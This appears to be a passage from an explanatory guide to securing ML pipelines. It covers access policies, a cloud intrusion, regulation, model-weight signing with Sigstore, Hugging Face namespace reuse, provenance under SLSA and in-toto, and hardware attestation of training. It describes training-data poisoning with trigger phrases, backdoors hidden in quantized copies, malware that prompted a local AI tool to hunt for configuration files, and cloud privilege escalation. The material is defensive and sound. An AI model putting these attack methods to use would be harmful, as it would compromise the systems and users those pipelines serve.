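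MITRE also describes a low-water mark policy, which lets a program read anything but lowers its level to that of the least trusted file it has read. A train job that started at level 3 would drop to level 1 when it opened the cleaned set. Ten hours later, it could not save its results in a level 3 registry. MITRE calls this "rather disagreeable" because a program can lose access to files it needs and has to restart to regain its level.

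An audit version of that policy records the lowest level of any information that could have influenced each file, without blocking anything. It would label every support model 1, which is accurate but doesn't help Chika tell a poisoned candidate from a good one.

MITRE's ring policy is the closest match to how companies train models. Programs can't write above their own integrity level, but they may read anything, and each has to check its own inputs. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, the policy assumes that programs process their inputs correctly and produce output of a certain integrity level. MITRE expected some form of program verification to justify that trust.

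In this scheme, the support company trusts the prepare job to turn level 1 text into training data of a higher level. Such trust is easier to justify for a program that reads dates from a form, because its author can define a valid date and test for it. Nobody has an equivalent definition of a harmless conversation, and a poisoned record may be a polite, grammatical exchange that contains the attacker's trigger phrase.

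NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) recommends analysing data for signs of poisoning and tampering before training, and verifying its source when known. It also suggests having a person examine the data. These checks make poisoning harder, but they fall well short of verification in MITRE's sense. The company therefore also depends on its tests and Chika's approval before treating a candidate as fit for production.

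### The UNC6426 intrusion

In 2025, attackers used one developer's stolen token to gain full control of a company's AWS environment in less than 72 hours. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated the case, and Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes it. Google calls the attackers UNC6426 and does not name the victim.

The attack began on August 24, 2025, when an unknown group inserted a credential stealer called QUIETVAULT into Nx, a popular package on npm, the public index of JavaScript software. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the group had exploited a vulnerable GitHub workflow to publish the altered versions. An employee of the victim organization later opened a code editor with an Nx plugin, which triggered an update and ran the malware. QUIETVAULT prompted an AI tool already on the machine to search for configuration files. It also stole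 the employee's GitHub token and uploaded it to a public repository.

Two days later UNC6426 was exploring the victim's GitHub environment with Nord Stream, a tool that extracts secrets by running malicious pipelines. The tool exposed the credentials of a GitHub service account, an account used by programs. On the third day the attackers used that account to exploit the OIDC trust between GitHub and AWS and obtain temporary credentials for a deployment role.

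The role could create new roles and use CloudFormation, an AWS service that creates cloud resources from a template. The attackers submitted a template whose only purpose was to create a role with AWS's standard administrator policy. They then read files in storage, shut down production servers and databases, decrypted application keys and made the victim's internal repositories public. The victim detected the intrusion three days after the first compromise, when the damage had already happened, and quickly contained it.

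Short-lived credentials didn't prevent this attack, because the attackers could request new ones through the victim's pipeline. A trust rule limited to a protected branch might have kept them from obtaining the role. Once they had it, the damage depended on the role's permissions. If the role could only have updated an existing application, they could still have deployed malicious code, but they couldn't have made themselves administrators.

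Any calculation of an identity's reach therefore has to include permission to create roles. If the support company's release job had that permission, the access table would still show write access to only one store, but a thief could create a role that can write to all six. MITRE identified the same problem in 1977 in the file system of Multics, an early multi-user operating system. Anyone who could modify a directory could grant themselves access to everything beneath it, so MITRE counted those users as having potential access to each file there.

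Google recommends removing deployment accounts' permission to create roles, and letting them update existing CloudFormation stacks but not create new ones. A stack is the group of resources that one template describes. Blocking the creation of new stacks is not enough by itself, because an account with permission to create roles can also add one by updating an existing stack. Google also suggests granting high-risk permissions only for a limited time or after a second approval, and alerting staff whenever a pipeline account creates an administrator role.

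Outsiders can't check the details of an anonymous case, but the escalation used ordinary AWS features, and other attackers have targeted the same kind of account. Google also describes a 2025 theft of several million dollars from a cryptocurrency organization, which it attributes with moderate confidence to a North Korean group. The attackers reconfigured the victim's CI/CD system to write service account tokens to its logs, and one token had high privileges. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* (2026) reports that an extortion gang it calls JINX-0163 consistently targets service accounts and cloud roles instead of ordinary users. In some cases, a single identity with too many permissions helped the gang obtain a full inventory of an organization's secrets.

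### What official guidance and law require

NIST's guide to CI/CD pipelines, finalized in February 2024, recommends that companies authenticate every person or program that builds, packages or deploys software and assign permissions to each. It also recommends defining roles with specific permissions for tasks such as committing code and moving packages in or out of a repository. Under the guide, developers who can approve merges should not approve their own. The guide is about ordinary software and mentions model registries only in a note.

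NIST's guidance on AI development, final since July 2024, recommends least privilege for all training pipelines and model registries, and separate storage for weights and training data. The support company's six stores meet the second recommendation. NIST also recommends allowing only indirect access to weights and suggests that companies consider blocking all human access to them. The company could make the evaluate job's access indirect by having it send test questions to a service that runs the candidate, so the job never needs to read the weight files.

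This guidance is voluntary for most private companies, and NIST describes it as a starting point, not a checklist. It omits most data governance and the deployment and operation of AI systems, so the support company would need other guidance for those parts of its pipeline.

More specific advice is still in draft. In January 2026 NIST published an outline of a control overlay, which adapts its general security controls to a particular kind of system. NIST (2026) suggests giving training pipelines, running models and monitoring programs their own unshared identities, and restricting service accounts to specific datasets, model artifacts and computing resources. This closely matches the separate accounts in the access table. However, the outline covers predictive AI, such as models that forecast equipment failures or screen job applicants. NIST plans separate volumes for generative AI, which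 would cover the support model, and for AI developers.

The schedule appears to have slipped. NIST had planned to issue the first drafts for public comment by the end of June 2026 and finish the whole series in 2027. As of October 20, the project's official web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had only the January outline for this series. The project's new name follows a September executive order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

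Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorized people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their cybersecurity safeguards must include measures against the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. The article doesn't prescribe separate accounts or any other form of access control, so companies have to decide which measures meet the standard.

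The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment in force since July 27 had postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to systems in listed areas such as hiring, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary customer-support chatbot would probably fall outside both groups, while a model that screens job applicants would have to comply from December 2027.

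## Signing model weights

A store's access rules don't protect copies outside that store, such as the four weight files that the support company's release job copies to production, or a model that a user downloads from a public hub. A signature can travel with the files, so anyone who receives a copy can still check it against the signature.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), treats a signature as a claim by an identity. In the simplest case, the signer vouches for a model with a particular digest. The recipient decides whether to trust the signer and can withdraw that trust if a claim proves false. Signers can also make claims about how they built a model or how it scored on a test, but the weight files alone can't support those claims.

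### The OpenSSF format

A model is a folder of files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if each file is signed separately, users could combine signed files that don't belong together. An attacker could put three weight files from the current support model beside one from last month's release, and all four signatures would verify. Packing the folder into one signed archive would prevent this, but then a small edit to a configuration file would mean signing and redistributing all 16 GB.

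Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that puts one signature on a list of digests. The signing program works in four steps:

1. It hashes every file in the model's folder.
2. It writes the file paths and digests into a list called a manifest, in a fixed order, so that identical folders always produce identical manifests.
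3. It places the manifest in an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software files, and signs the statement. An envelope format keeps the statement and signature together.
4. It adds the material needed for verification, such as a certificate, and saves everything as a single file called a bundle beside the model.

For the support model, the manifest might look like this, with the digests shortened:

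```
config.json                         b71e…
model-00001-of-00004.safetensors    5a0d…
model-00002-of-00004.safetensors    c338…
model-00003-of-00004.safetensors    e7b2…
model-00004-of-00004.safetensors    04f9…
tokenizer.json                      8d61…
```

Because the bundle is a separate file, signing leaves the weights unchanged and works with any model format.

The train job can't sign the system prompt and serving configuration, because the release job adds them later, so the release job has to sign the complete folder. CoSAI recommends one signature as soon as training ends and another at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between. The release job should verify the train job's signature before adding its own, or it may sign weights that someone has already swapped.

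### Signing without a stored key

A private signing key in the train job's settings would be another static secret for a thief to copy. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, lets the job create a new key for each signature. Meiklejohn and colleagues built their model-signing library on it. The train job would sign a model as follows:

1. The job requests an OIDC token from GitHub, as it does for AWS, but names Sigstore as the audience.
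2. It generates a private key and the matching public key.
3. It sends the token, the public key and proof that it holds the private key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
4. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the train workflow. The certificate is typically valid for only 10 minutes.
5. The job signs the statement and no longer needs the private key.
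6. It sends the signature, the certificate and the digest to Rekor, Sigstore's public log. Rekor records them and returns proof that it has done so.

The certificate will usually have expired by the time anyone checks the model, but the log entry's timestamp lets a verifier confirm that the job signed the model during the 10 minutes the certificate was valid. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that users can therefore verify the model at any later date.

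Rekor uses a Merkle tree to prove that an entry is in its log. It hashes each entry, hashes the resulting digests together in pairs, and repeats this until a single root digest remains. For each proof, Rekor supplies the neighbouring digest at each level, and the verifier uses these to recompute the root. The number of digests in a proof grows with the logarithm of the log's size. With a billion entries, a proof needs about 30 digests, which take up less than a kilobyte, so a verifier can check one model without downloading the whole log.

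The log makes misuse visible but doesn't prevent it. Meiklejohn and colleagues compare it to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates that followed the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a certificate issuer. Website owners can search those logs for certificates they never requested. The support company could likewise compare every log entry for its train workflow with its own list of training runs. An employee who secretly signed an extra model would leave an entry, but someone would have to check the log to notice it.

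A public log also shows outsiders which repository signs models and when. OMS works with private Sigstore instances too, so the company could keep its log internal, but its own administrators would then control the record meant to expose insiders.

### What a verifier has to check

Suppose an attacker changes one byte in the third weight file after the train job has signed the model. A production server then verifies the bundle before loading the weights. It first checks the signature on the statement, along with the certificate and log entry. This check passes because the attacker has not changed the statement. Next, the server confirms that the certificate identifies the expected train workflow. Finally, it hashes the files. The third file's digest starts with `19ce`, but the digest in the manifest starts with `e7b2`, so the server rejects the model.

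The attacker could try to fix the mismatch, with these results:

| Attacker's action | Signature valid? | Expected signer? | Files match manifest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes one byte in the third file | yes | yes | no |
| Also puts the new digest in the manifest | no | yes | yes |
| Signs the new manifest from another account | yes | no | yes |
| Signs the altered model from inside the train job | yes | yes | yes |

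Red Hat demonstrates the file check on a small IBM model. After signing the folder, it deletes the configuration file and reruns the verifier, which reports "Signature mismatch". The message is imprecise, since the signature is intact and only the folder has changed. Verifiers should also reject any file not listed in the manifest, because the serving software might load it.

The third row of the table is the reason that a valid signature proves little by itself. Anyone with an account at a provider that Sigstore accepts can obtain a certificate and sign any model. The verification command therefore asks for the expected identity and the service that issued it:

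```
model_signing verify sigstore support-model/ \
  --signature model.sig \
  --identity "$TRAIN_WORKFLOW" \
  --identity_provider "$GITHUB_TOKEN_SERVICE"
```

The verifier needs the issuer because two identity providers could give the name `ana` to different people. The expected identity also has to be precise. If the company accepted signatures from any workflow in its repository, the attacker who created the branch `test-1` could sign a model there and pass all three checks. The production servers need to get the expected identity from a place the attacker can't edit. If they read it from a file beside the model, the attacker could replace both.

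None of the checks catches the attack in the last row, because malicious code inside the train job can alter the weights before the job hashes and signs them.

### The cost of hashing

Signing a digest takes the same time for any model, but computing it means reading every byte. Meiklejohn and colleagues timed their library on a machine with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory:

| Model repository | Size | Time to hash | Time to hash and sign |
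|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 GB | 1.05 s | 1.48 s |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 262 GB | 157 s | 158 s |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 GB | 1,941 s | 1,941 s |

Hashing ran at about 28 GB per second for the smallest of these repositories and about 1.2 GB per second for the largest. The difference comes mainly from storage. Linux keeps recently used files in memory, but when a model is too big to fit, the program has to read it from disk, which is slower. The support company's 16 GB would take well under a second at the faster rate and roughly 14 seconds at the slower one. Saving a model takes longer than hashing it. A 1 TB file took 4,151 seconds to save and 800 to hash, so hashing added 19% to the save time. Verification requires the same hashing, plus about 6 milliseconds to check the signature, and works offline.

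The library reaches these speeds by cutting large files into chunks, 1 GB each by default, and hashing the chunks in parallel. It then hashes the list of results:

digest = H(H(C₁) ‖ H(C₂) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ))

Here H is the hash function, C₁ to Cₙ are the chunks, and ‖ joins one result to the next. The output differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 digest, so a user can't compare it directly with digests like the ones positron-ai publishes. The signer and verifier must also use the same chunk size.

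CoSAI advises checking a model immediately before loading it, since someone could alter the files after an earlier check. Each check delays loading, and the delays accumulate for a service that often restarts or swaps models. Some servers also load weights from storage straight into GPU memory, bypassing the CPU that would normally do the hashing.

Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, move the hashing to the GPU. Their fastest design leaves the weights in place in GPU memory and divides them into blocks of 8,192 bytes. Each GPU thread hashes one block, and further rounds combine the digests in pairs, as in Rekor's Merkle tree. For the 1.6-billion-parameter GPT2-XL, this took 54 MB of extra memory. A simpler design that first copied all the layers into one continuous block took an extra 8.6 GB, as much as the model itself. A third design produces a separate digest for each layer. It is usually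 slower, but it would let a verifier confirm that fine-tuning left certain layers unchanged.

Sentry's fastest design ran 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on a CPU. The largest gain was for GPT2-XL with the SHA-3 hash function. With SHA-256, which many CPUs have special instructions for, the gain on the same GPU was at most 30 times. The CPU baseline was also weak. It hashed the data in sequence and took up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, while the chunked method of Meiklejohn and colleagues handled more than three times as much data in about a second. The hardware differed, and their files were probably already in memory, but Sentry's lead over a parallel CPU method would likely be much smaller.

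Sentry still has the advantage of checking the copy that will run, so it can catch changes made on disk or in transit. It assumes the verifying machine is secure, because an intruder who controls that machine could skip the check. It also works only on NVIDIA GPUs, and the largest model Gan and Ghodsi tested was GPT2-XL.

Datasets need a different method because training jobs read their records in random order. Sentry hashes each record and adds the digests, using arithmetic that discards overflow. The total is the same in any order, so the job can keep a running sum while it trains and compare the final value with the signed one. With small batches of images, this took 13% of the data-processing time, compared with 41% on a CPU. But the check can't finish until the job has read the whole dataset. If the support company's training data failed the check, the train job would already have used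 it and would have to discard the weights.

### The case for signing open models

In their position paper for ICML, a machine-learning conference, Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that attacks on open models are serious enough for the field to deploy protections now. Publishers describe their models in documents called model cards, but users cannot verify what a card says. Researchers have found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest model hub, as well as accounts posing as well-known organizations. They also found 1,681 leaked access tokens that could have let attackers upload models under other people's names. Because some of these attacks rely on deceiving users, Meiklejohn and colleagues consider full prevention unrealistic and aim to make tampering detectable.

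The paper also covers the objections that open models have more urgent problems, that the tools are changing too quickly to standardize, and that any workable solution would add too much overhead. Its timings largely answer the overhead objection, at least for models the size of the support company's. To address the objection about changing tools, the paper proposes that hubs add signing to their upload process, so that signing doesn't depend on any particular training framework.

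Meiklejohn and colleagues make a weaker case for urgency, because signing addresses only some of the attacks they list. Someone who uploads malware from their own account can sign it validly. Impersonation still works on users who don't know which signer to expect. If a hub signs every upload automatically, a thief with a leaked token also gets a valid signature, although the real owner might notice the log entry. Signing is most useful against anyone, including the hub itself, who replaces a model after its publisher has signed it. Meiklejohn and colleagues also acknowledge that a signature doesn't show how a model behaves or how its publisher produced it.

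Earlier signing schemes attracted few users. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their changes with keys they manage themselves, but studies from 2023 and 2024 found that publishers used the feature for fewer than 2% of models. PyPI stopped accepting similar signatures in 2023, partly because few publishers used them and many could not be verified. Sigstore removes the work of managing keys, and a hub could make signing the default.

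NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing its models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has used OMS to sign all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. However, an NVIDIA security white paper describes complete coverage as an eventual goal. NVIDIA signs models just before publication, so the signatures can't reveal tampering between training and signing.

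Users also have to check the signatures. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that the company's serving software compares checksums automatically, but users verify signatures separately, by downloading the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate and then running the verifier. All three files come from NGC, so an attacker who controlled that service could replace them together. Users can reduce this risk by keeping a trusted copy of the certificate.

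Kaggle, Google's data science hub, has prototyped automatic model signing. In the prototype, described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), authors upload models as usual and Kaggle signs each one under the uploader's Kaggle identity, then verifies the signature and displays the result. OpenSSF presents this as an experiment and a blueprint for other hubs, so it isn't evidence that most Kaggle models are signed.

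### When a stranger takes over an account name

Hugging Face identifies each model by an account name and a model name. When an organization deletes its account, anyone can register the account name again. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, show in *Model Namespace Reuse* how an attacker could exploit this.

The attack can happen in two ways. If the original owner deletes the account and its models, any program that requests a model gets an error until someone else registers the account name and uploads a replacement, which gives users some warning. If the owner first transfers the model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one. When the owner later deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the stranger's upload takes priority over the redirect, and users start receiving a different model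 without any interruption or change to their code.

Saraf and Balassiano found models with abandoned names that Google's Vertex AI platform still listed as verified for deployment. They registered one of the names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their machine. When Vertex AI deployed it, they gained access to the container running the model. The same method gave them access on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, with the permissions of the machine that served the model. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names a stranger could claim. Since they reported the problem in February 2025, Google has scanned daily for models with abandoned names and blocked their deployment.

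The support company's train job would be exposed if it fetched its base model by name alone. Saraf and Balassiano recommend requesting a specific commit or keeping a vetted copy in trusted storage. Either would protect the company, because the stranger's new repository would not contain the original commit, and the stored copy would not depend on the hub.

Whether a signature would help depends on who vouches for the signer. If the original publisher signed through a GitHub workflow and the train job accepts only signatures from that workflow, the stranger's model fails the check. Under a scheme like Kaggle's, the signer's identity comes from the hub account. If the hub identified accounts only by name and allowed names to be reused, the stranger would get the identity with the name and could produce a valid signature. A hub that issues identities therefore needs to retire old names or add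 permanent account numbers, as GitHub now does in its tokens.

### Fine-tuned and quantized copies

Fine-tuning the base model produces four new weight files with new digests, so the publisher's signature doesn't match them. CoSAI calls for a new signature after any process that alters a model, including fine-tuning and quantization. OpenSSF recommends verifying a model's signature before using that model as input for another. The train job should therefore check the base model's signature before training and sign its own output. The new signature makes the support company responsible for the result, but doesn't show that the job started from the base model it checked.

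Third parties often convert a developer's signed weights into quantized copies, which the developer's signature doesn't cover. The converter can sign the copy, but Liu and Tsai explain that this signature shows only who published it and isn't connected to the developer's signature. A dishonest converter can insert a backdoor and still produce a valid signature.

Liu and Tsai propose that the converter sign a manifest of everything that went into the copy. The manifest would list the digest of the source weights, the quantization recipe, the calibration data, the build environment and other components such as the tokenizer. Anyone could then repeat the conversion and compare the digests. An exact match would show that the copy came from the listed inputs.

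Legitimate conversions can also differ from one machine to another, so Liu and Tsai tested whether statistics could distinguish those differences from tampering. Random changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights, or 16 million weights in a model the size of the support company's, could pass as ordinary variation. A small targeted edit to the embeddings, the weights that represent individual tokens, also escaped detection. Liu and Tsai therefore rely on exact matches.

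Even an exact match doesn't establish that the source weights are safe. An attacker can design full-precision weights that behave normally but become harmful when someone quantizes them. An honest converter would then produce the harmful copy, and anyone who repeated the conversion would get the same file.

### Withdrawing a signing identity

In May 2026 OpenAI had to replace the certificates it used to sign its apps. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that malware from a compromised JavaScript library had reached two employees' devices. The attackers accessed some of the internal repositories those employees could open and took a limited number of credentials. The affected repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's apps, including its Windows, macOS and iOS apps. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates.

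OpenAI announced the problem on May 13 but planned to wait until June 12 to fully revoke its old macOS certificate. Revoking it immediately could have made macOS block new downloads and first launches of genuine apps, so the company gave users 30 days to update. Meanwhile, it arranged to stop new notarizations with the old certificate. Notarization is Apple's check on an app, and macOS by default blocks apps that lack it. A thief with the certificate could still have signed a fake ChatGPT app, but users would have had to override a warning to open it. OpenAI also reviewed its past notarizations for software it didn't recognize.

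This was OpenAI's second certificate replacement in two months. The Hacker News (2026) reports that OpenAI also replaced its macOS certificates in April, after a GitHub workflow that signed its apps downloaded a malicious version of Axios, another JavaScript library.

Sigstore would help a model publisher much more in a case like May's than in one like April's. In May, the attackers reached repositories that held long-lived signing material. A job that creates a new key for each signature leaves no such material in a repository. In April, the malicious library had entered the signing workflow. From there, it could request a Sigstore certificate under the workflow's genuine identity and sign any file.

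Short-lived certificates also don't cancel signatures that an intruder has already made. Suppose someone controlled the support company's train job from December 2 to December 5. Any model they signed would still verify years later, because the log would show that the certificate was valid when the model was signed. To block those models, the company would have to change what its production servers accept. Rejecting everything the train workflow ever signed would be safest, but it would also block the genuine model now in production, perhaps the next time a server restarted.

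The company could instead reject signatures from those four days, using the log to find them. If the thief had stolen a long-lived key and signatures didn't have to be logged, the thief could have signed models privately, and the company would have no complete list. Even with the log, the company has to know when the intrusion began. If it can't tell, it may have to retire the identity and re-sign the older models it still trusts. It can't use the old signatures to choose those models, so it would need records of the code, data and machines that produced each one.

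## Provenance: records of how a model was made

Provenance is the record of which source, inputs, job and builder produced an artifact. The builder is the platform that ran the job, including its machines. With such a record for each older model, the support company could identify the models built on a machine or trained on a dataset the intruder had touched, and keep the rest.

A signature identifies who vouches for a file, but not how the signer got it. Ana could sign four weight files from the train job, or four that a stranger emailed her, and the signatures would verify either way. A provenance record lists the code, data and machine used to make the model. The record also needs a signature, because anyone can write a plausible one.

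Many companies already keep similar records in an experiment tracker, such as Weights & Biases, which logs the settings, scores and files of each training run. Spoczynski and colleagues note that these tools typically hold unauthenticated metadata. If Ana can edit the entry for a run, so can a thief with her password. Even if nobody tampers with the entry, it may describe a different file from the one in the registry. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, call it a core gap that companies rarely use cryptography to tie claims about data, code and build environment to the artifacts those claims describe.

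The support company needs a record of how each model was made, even though its access policy lets only the train job write to the candidate registry. SLSA, a set of supply-chain security guidelines, advises against inferring an artifact's origin from access settings, because companies rarely get those settings right and keep them right. Even a perfect policy would not show which commit and dataset the job used.

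### Steps and signers in in-toto

The statement format in the OMS bundle comes from in-toto, an open-source framework that can also check a whole sequence of steps. A project owner writes and signs a layout, which lists the steps in order and the principals, called functionaries, who may perform each one. When a functionary performs a step, the software writes a link file that records the command and the files involved. In the framework's *Layout Creation Example*, Alice signs the layout, which contains the public keys of Bob and Carl. A verifier uses those keys to check the link files that Bob and Carl sign for their own steps.

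The support company's layout might contain these rules:

| Step | Who may perform it | What its input must match |
|---|---|---|
| prepare | prepare job | – |
| train | train job | cleaned set from prepare |
| evaluate | evaluate job | weights from train |
| release | release job | weights from train, report from evaluate |

If someone skips the evaluate step, its link file is missing and the check fails. If Ana trains a model in a notebook, the link file has the wrong signer. If an attacker swaps a weight file between training and testing, the file's digest at the start of the evaluate job differs from its digest at the end of the train job.

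The layout's signing key needs strong protection, because anyone who holds it can sign a layout that omits the evaluate step. The link files are also vulnerable, because each functionary signs an account of its own work. Malicious code inside the train job can record the approved command and dataset while doing something else.

### The SLSA build levels

SLSA stands for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. Its build levels grade how hard it is to forge a provenance record, and they depend mostly on who writes the record:

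| Level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | nothing |
| 1 | a provenance record exists | mistakes, such as a release from the wrong commit |
| 2 | a hosted platform generates and signs the record | tampering after the build |
| 3 | the platform also isolates runs and protects its signing secrets | tampering during the build |

SLSA's *Build* states that a level 1 record is trivial to forge. Forging a level 2 record requires a deliberate attack, though the attack may be easy.

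Level 3 also prevents runs from influencing one another, even within the same project, and keeps user-defined steps from reaching the secrets used to sign the record. On a level 2 platform, a malicious library running inside the train job may be able to get a false record signed or leave files behind for the next run. On a level 3 platform, the job can't touch the part of the system that produces the record. *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a set of conference slides, describes how GitLab's backend builds and signs the record after the job has finished, so a compromised job never sees the signing token. The slides also call for runners that return to a trustworthy state after each job.

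According to SLSA, moving from level 2 to level 3 means that users trust the platform instead of every developer who can influence the pipeline. Developers on GitHub can reach level 3 by calling a shared reusable workflow instead of writing their own. If the support company did this, Ana could no longer change how the train job produces its record, but whoever maintains the shared workflow could.

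Many participants at the September 2025 summit that Rahman and colleagues describe were unsure how to interpret the levels or apply them to their own systems.

### A record of one training run

Here is a record for the support company's training run. It follows SLSA's provenance format, with digests shortened and plain names in place of addresses:

```
subject
  model-00001-of-00004.safetensors   sha256     5a0d…
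  model-00002-of-00004.safetensors   sha256     c338…
  model-00003-of-00004.safetensors   sha256     e7b2…
  model-00004-of-00004.safetensors   sha256     04f9…

buildDefinition
  buildType                 GitHub Actions workflow
  externalParameters
    repository              support-co/support-model
    ref                     refs/heads/main
    workflow                .github/workflows/train.yml
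    settings                configs/support-8b.yaml
  resolvedDependencies
    source code             gitCommit  3f9c07be…
    cleaned conversations   sha256     91c4…
    base model              gitCommit  d27a…
    container image         sha256     6be0…

runDetails
  builder.id                support-co GPU runner 2
  invocationId              run 88213, attempt 1
  startedOn                 2026-12-05T09:00:00Z
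  finishedOn                2026-12-05T19:04:12Z
```

The subject of the provenance record is the output, and its digests match the manifest that the training job signed. The certificate with the record's signature identifies the signer. Verifiers should accept only particular pairs of signer and builder, so that they reject, for example, a record signed by GitHub for a build on Google's platform.

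The record omits the learning rate, the random seed and the number of passes through the data because they are in the settings file. SLSA recommends keeping configuration in files beside the source code, where the commit covers it, so a verifier checks one commit instead of fifty values. The external parameters are untrusted because the person who starts the run may choose them. A run from the branch `test-1` would still produce an authentic record, so the verifier has to notice the branch and reject it.

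A model's most important inputs are the dataset and the base model, and both belong under `resolvedDependencies`. SLSA requires a complete list of external parameters at level 3 but asks only for best effort on dependencies. GitHub can get the commit and the workflow from its own records, but the training script fetches the conversations and the base model later, so GitHub has to rely on the digests the job reports. Malicious code in the job could report the digest `91c4…` and train on something else.

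The company can narrow this gap by comparing the reported digest with the prepare job's record and checking the storage service's access log for other files the job read. It can also cut off the job's network access once the declared inputs have arrived, an idea participants in Rahman and colleagues' summit discussed for software builds. The script then couldn't download undeclared examples, although a malicious library could still include a few hundred in its own files.

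The record also stops at the base model's commit, because an artifact's SLSA level is independent of the levels of its dependencies. The support model could reach level 3 even if only the base model's developer knows how the base model was trained.

### When nobody can repeat the run

A verifier of the support model can check the commit, the dataset's hash and the weights' hash against the record. Even if all three match, they don't prove that running this code on this data produced these weights. A second training run can't resolve this, because even with the same code and data it would usually produce weights with a different hash.

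To get better evidence of how a model was made, researchers either run the training where the machine's operator can't interfere or save enough of the run for someone to recheck parts of it.

### Atlas

Spoczynski and colleagues rely on hardware in Atlas. They assume that a training service, a model hub or the model's producer may be dishonest, and that these parties may collude. Their adversary wants to get a legitimate signature on a tampered model or a false record. They trust the people who verify and use models, and the operator of the log that stores the records. They also assume the hardware has no known flaws, and they exclude physical attacks and side channels, which leak secrets through clues such as timing.

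Atlas runs each job in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. When the TEE starts, the hardware hashes the software loaded into it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This signed hash, another kind of attestation, lets a remote verifier check which program is running, even on a machine that belongs to someone else.

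A small program beside each job hashes everything that goes in and comes out. When the job finishes, the program signs these digests and the hardware evidence with a key generated in the TEE. It also includes the digest of the record behind each input:

train record = Sign(input digests, output digests, hardware evidence, H(prepare record))

The records form a chain, so if someone later rewrites the prepare record to hide a dataset, that record's digest no longer matches the one in the train record. The verifier first checks signatures and compares the artifacts with known good digests, then examines the hardware evidence, and finally follows the chain back as far as its policy requires.

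Spoczynski and colleagues built a prototype on Intel's TDX, which puts a whole virtual machine in a TEE, and tried it on two pipelines. One covered BERT, a widely used language model, from fine-tuning to deployment. The other fine-tuned BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, on Intel processors, with Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B as base models. The records included the settings and training progress for each base model. Atlas added less than 8% to training time, mostly for writing records. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and caching and parallel checks cut it by up to half.

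These results are limited. Spoczynski and colleagues call the performance tests preliminary and give no running times behind the 8%. They argue from Atlas's design that it would catch tampering, but they report no attempted attacks. They also leave training across several machines to future work. The prototype lacks attestation for GPUs, where the support company's train job does nearly all its arithmetic.

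A TEE also does not protect against a bad program that the company approved. If the container image includes a compromised library, the hardware will still measure the image correctly and run it in isolation.

### GPUs and distributed training in 2026

In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of evidence to a GPU. They connect an Intel TDX virtual machine to an NVIDIA H100, which can sign a report on its own firmware and configuration. For a fine-tuning run, the evidence combines the GPU's report with digests of the base model, tokenizer, settings, dataset and output weights. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a model the size of the support company's, using a method that trains only a small set of added weights. Taking the measurements added less than 11% overhead to common operations, compared with a machine that already had TDX on.

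Large datasets were harder, because training software often leaves the data on disk, where an attacker could change a record after an initial check. Like Sentry, PAL*M hashes each record as the job reads it and combines the results in a way that ignores their order, but it multiplies them where Sentry adds:

MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b)

Here h turns record b into a number in a finite field, and M_b is how many times the job read that record. PAL*M also attaches each record's index before hashing, so an attacker who supplies record 7 when the job asks for record 12 changes the result. These checks can add a lot of time to light work. Calculating statistics over a large book dataset took 577 minutes with them and 332 without, an increase of 74%. When the dataset fitted in protected memory, so that one hash was enough, the difference was about four seconds in more than five hours. The support company's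 conversations would probably fit in protected memory.

Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude side channels and physical attacks, such as tapping the memory connections or swapping the GPU. This exclusion matters if the training service itself is under suspicion, because its staff can open the machine.

NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips extend the protected area to several GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup that encrypts the links between the GPUs as well as the link to the CPU. Many companies still have older GPUs without these features. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, in which the provider gives the client hashes of intermediate states during fine-tuning, and a CPU's TEE later recomputes sampled parts of the run. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a system that keeps the model in the CPU's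 TEE, sends the heavy calculations to an ordinary GPU and rechecks a random sample of them.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe a system for distributed training without special hardware. It keeps a signed record of every weight update, with fingerprints of the data batch and of the model's state before and after the update. The state after one update has to match the state before the next, so nobody can replace the weights in between undetected. To save time, the system multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed, narrower matrix Q and hashes the smaller product θQ instead of all the weights. A change that leaves θQ the same has to alter more than a few weights.

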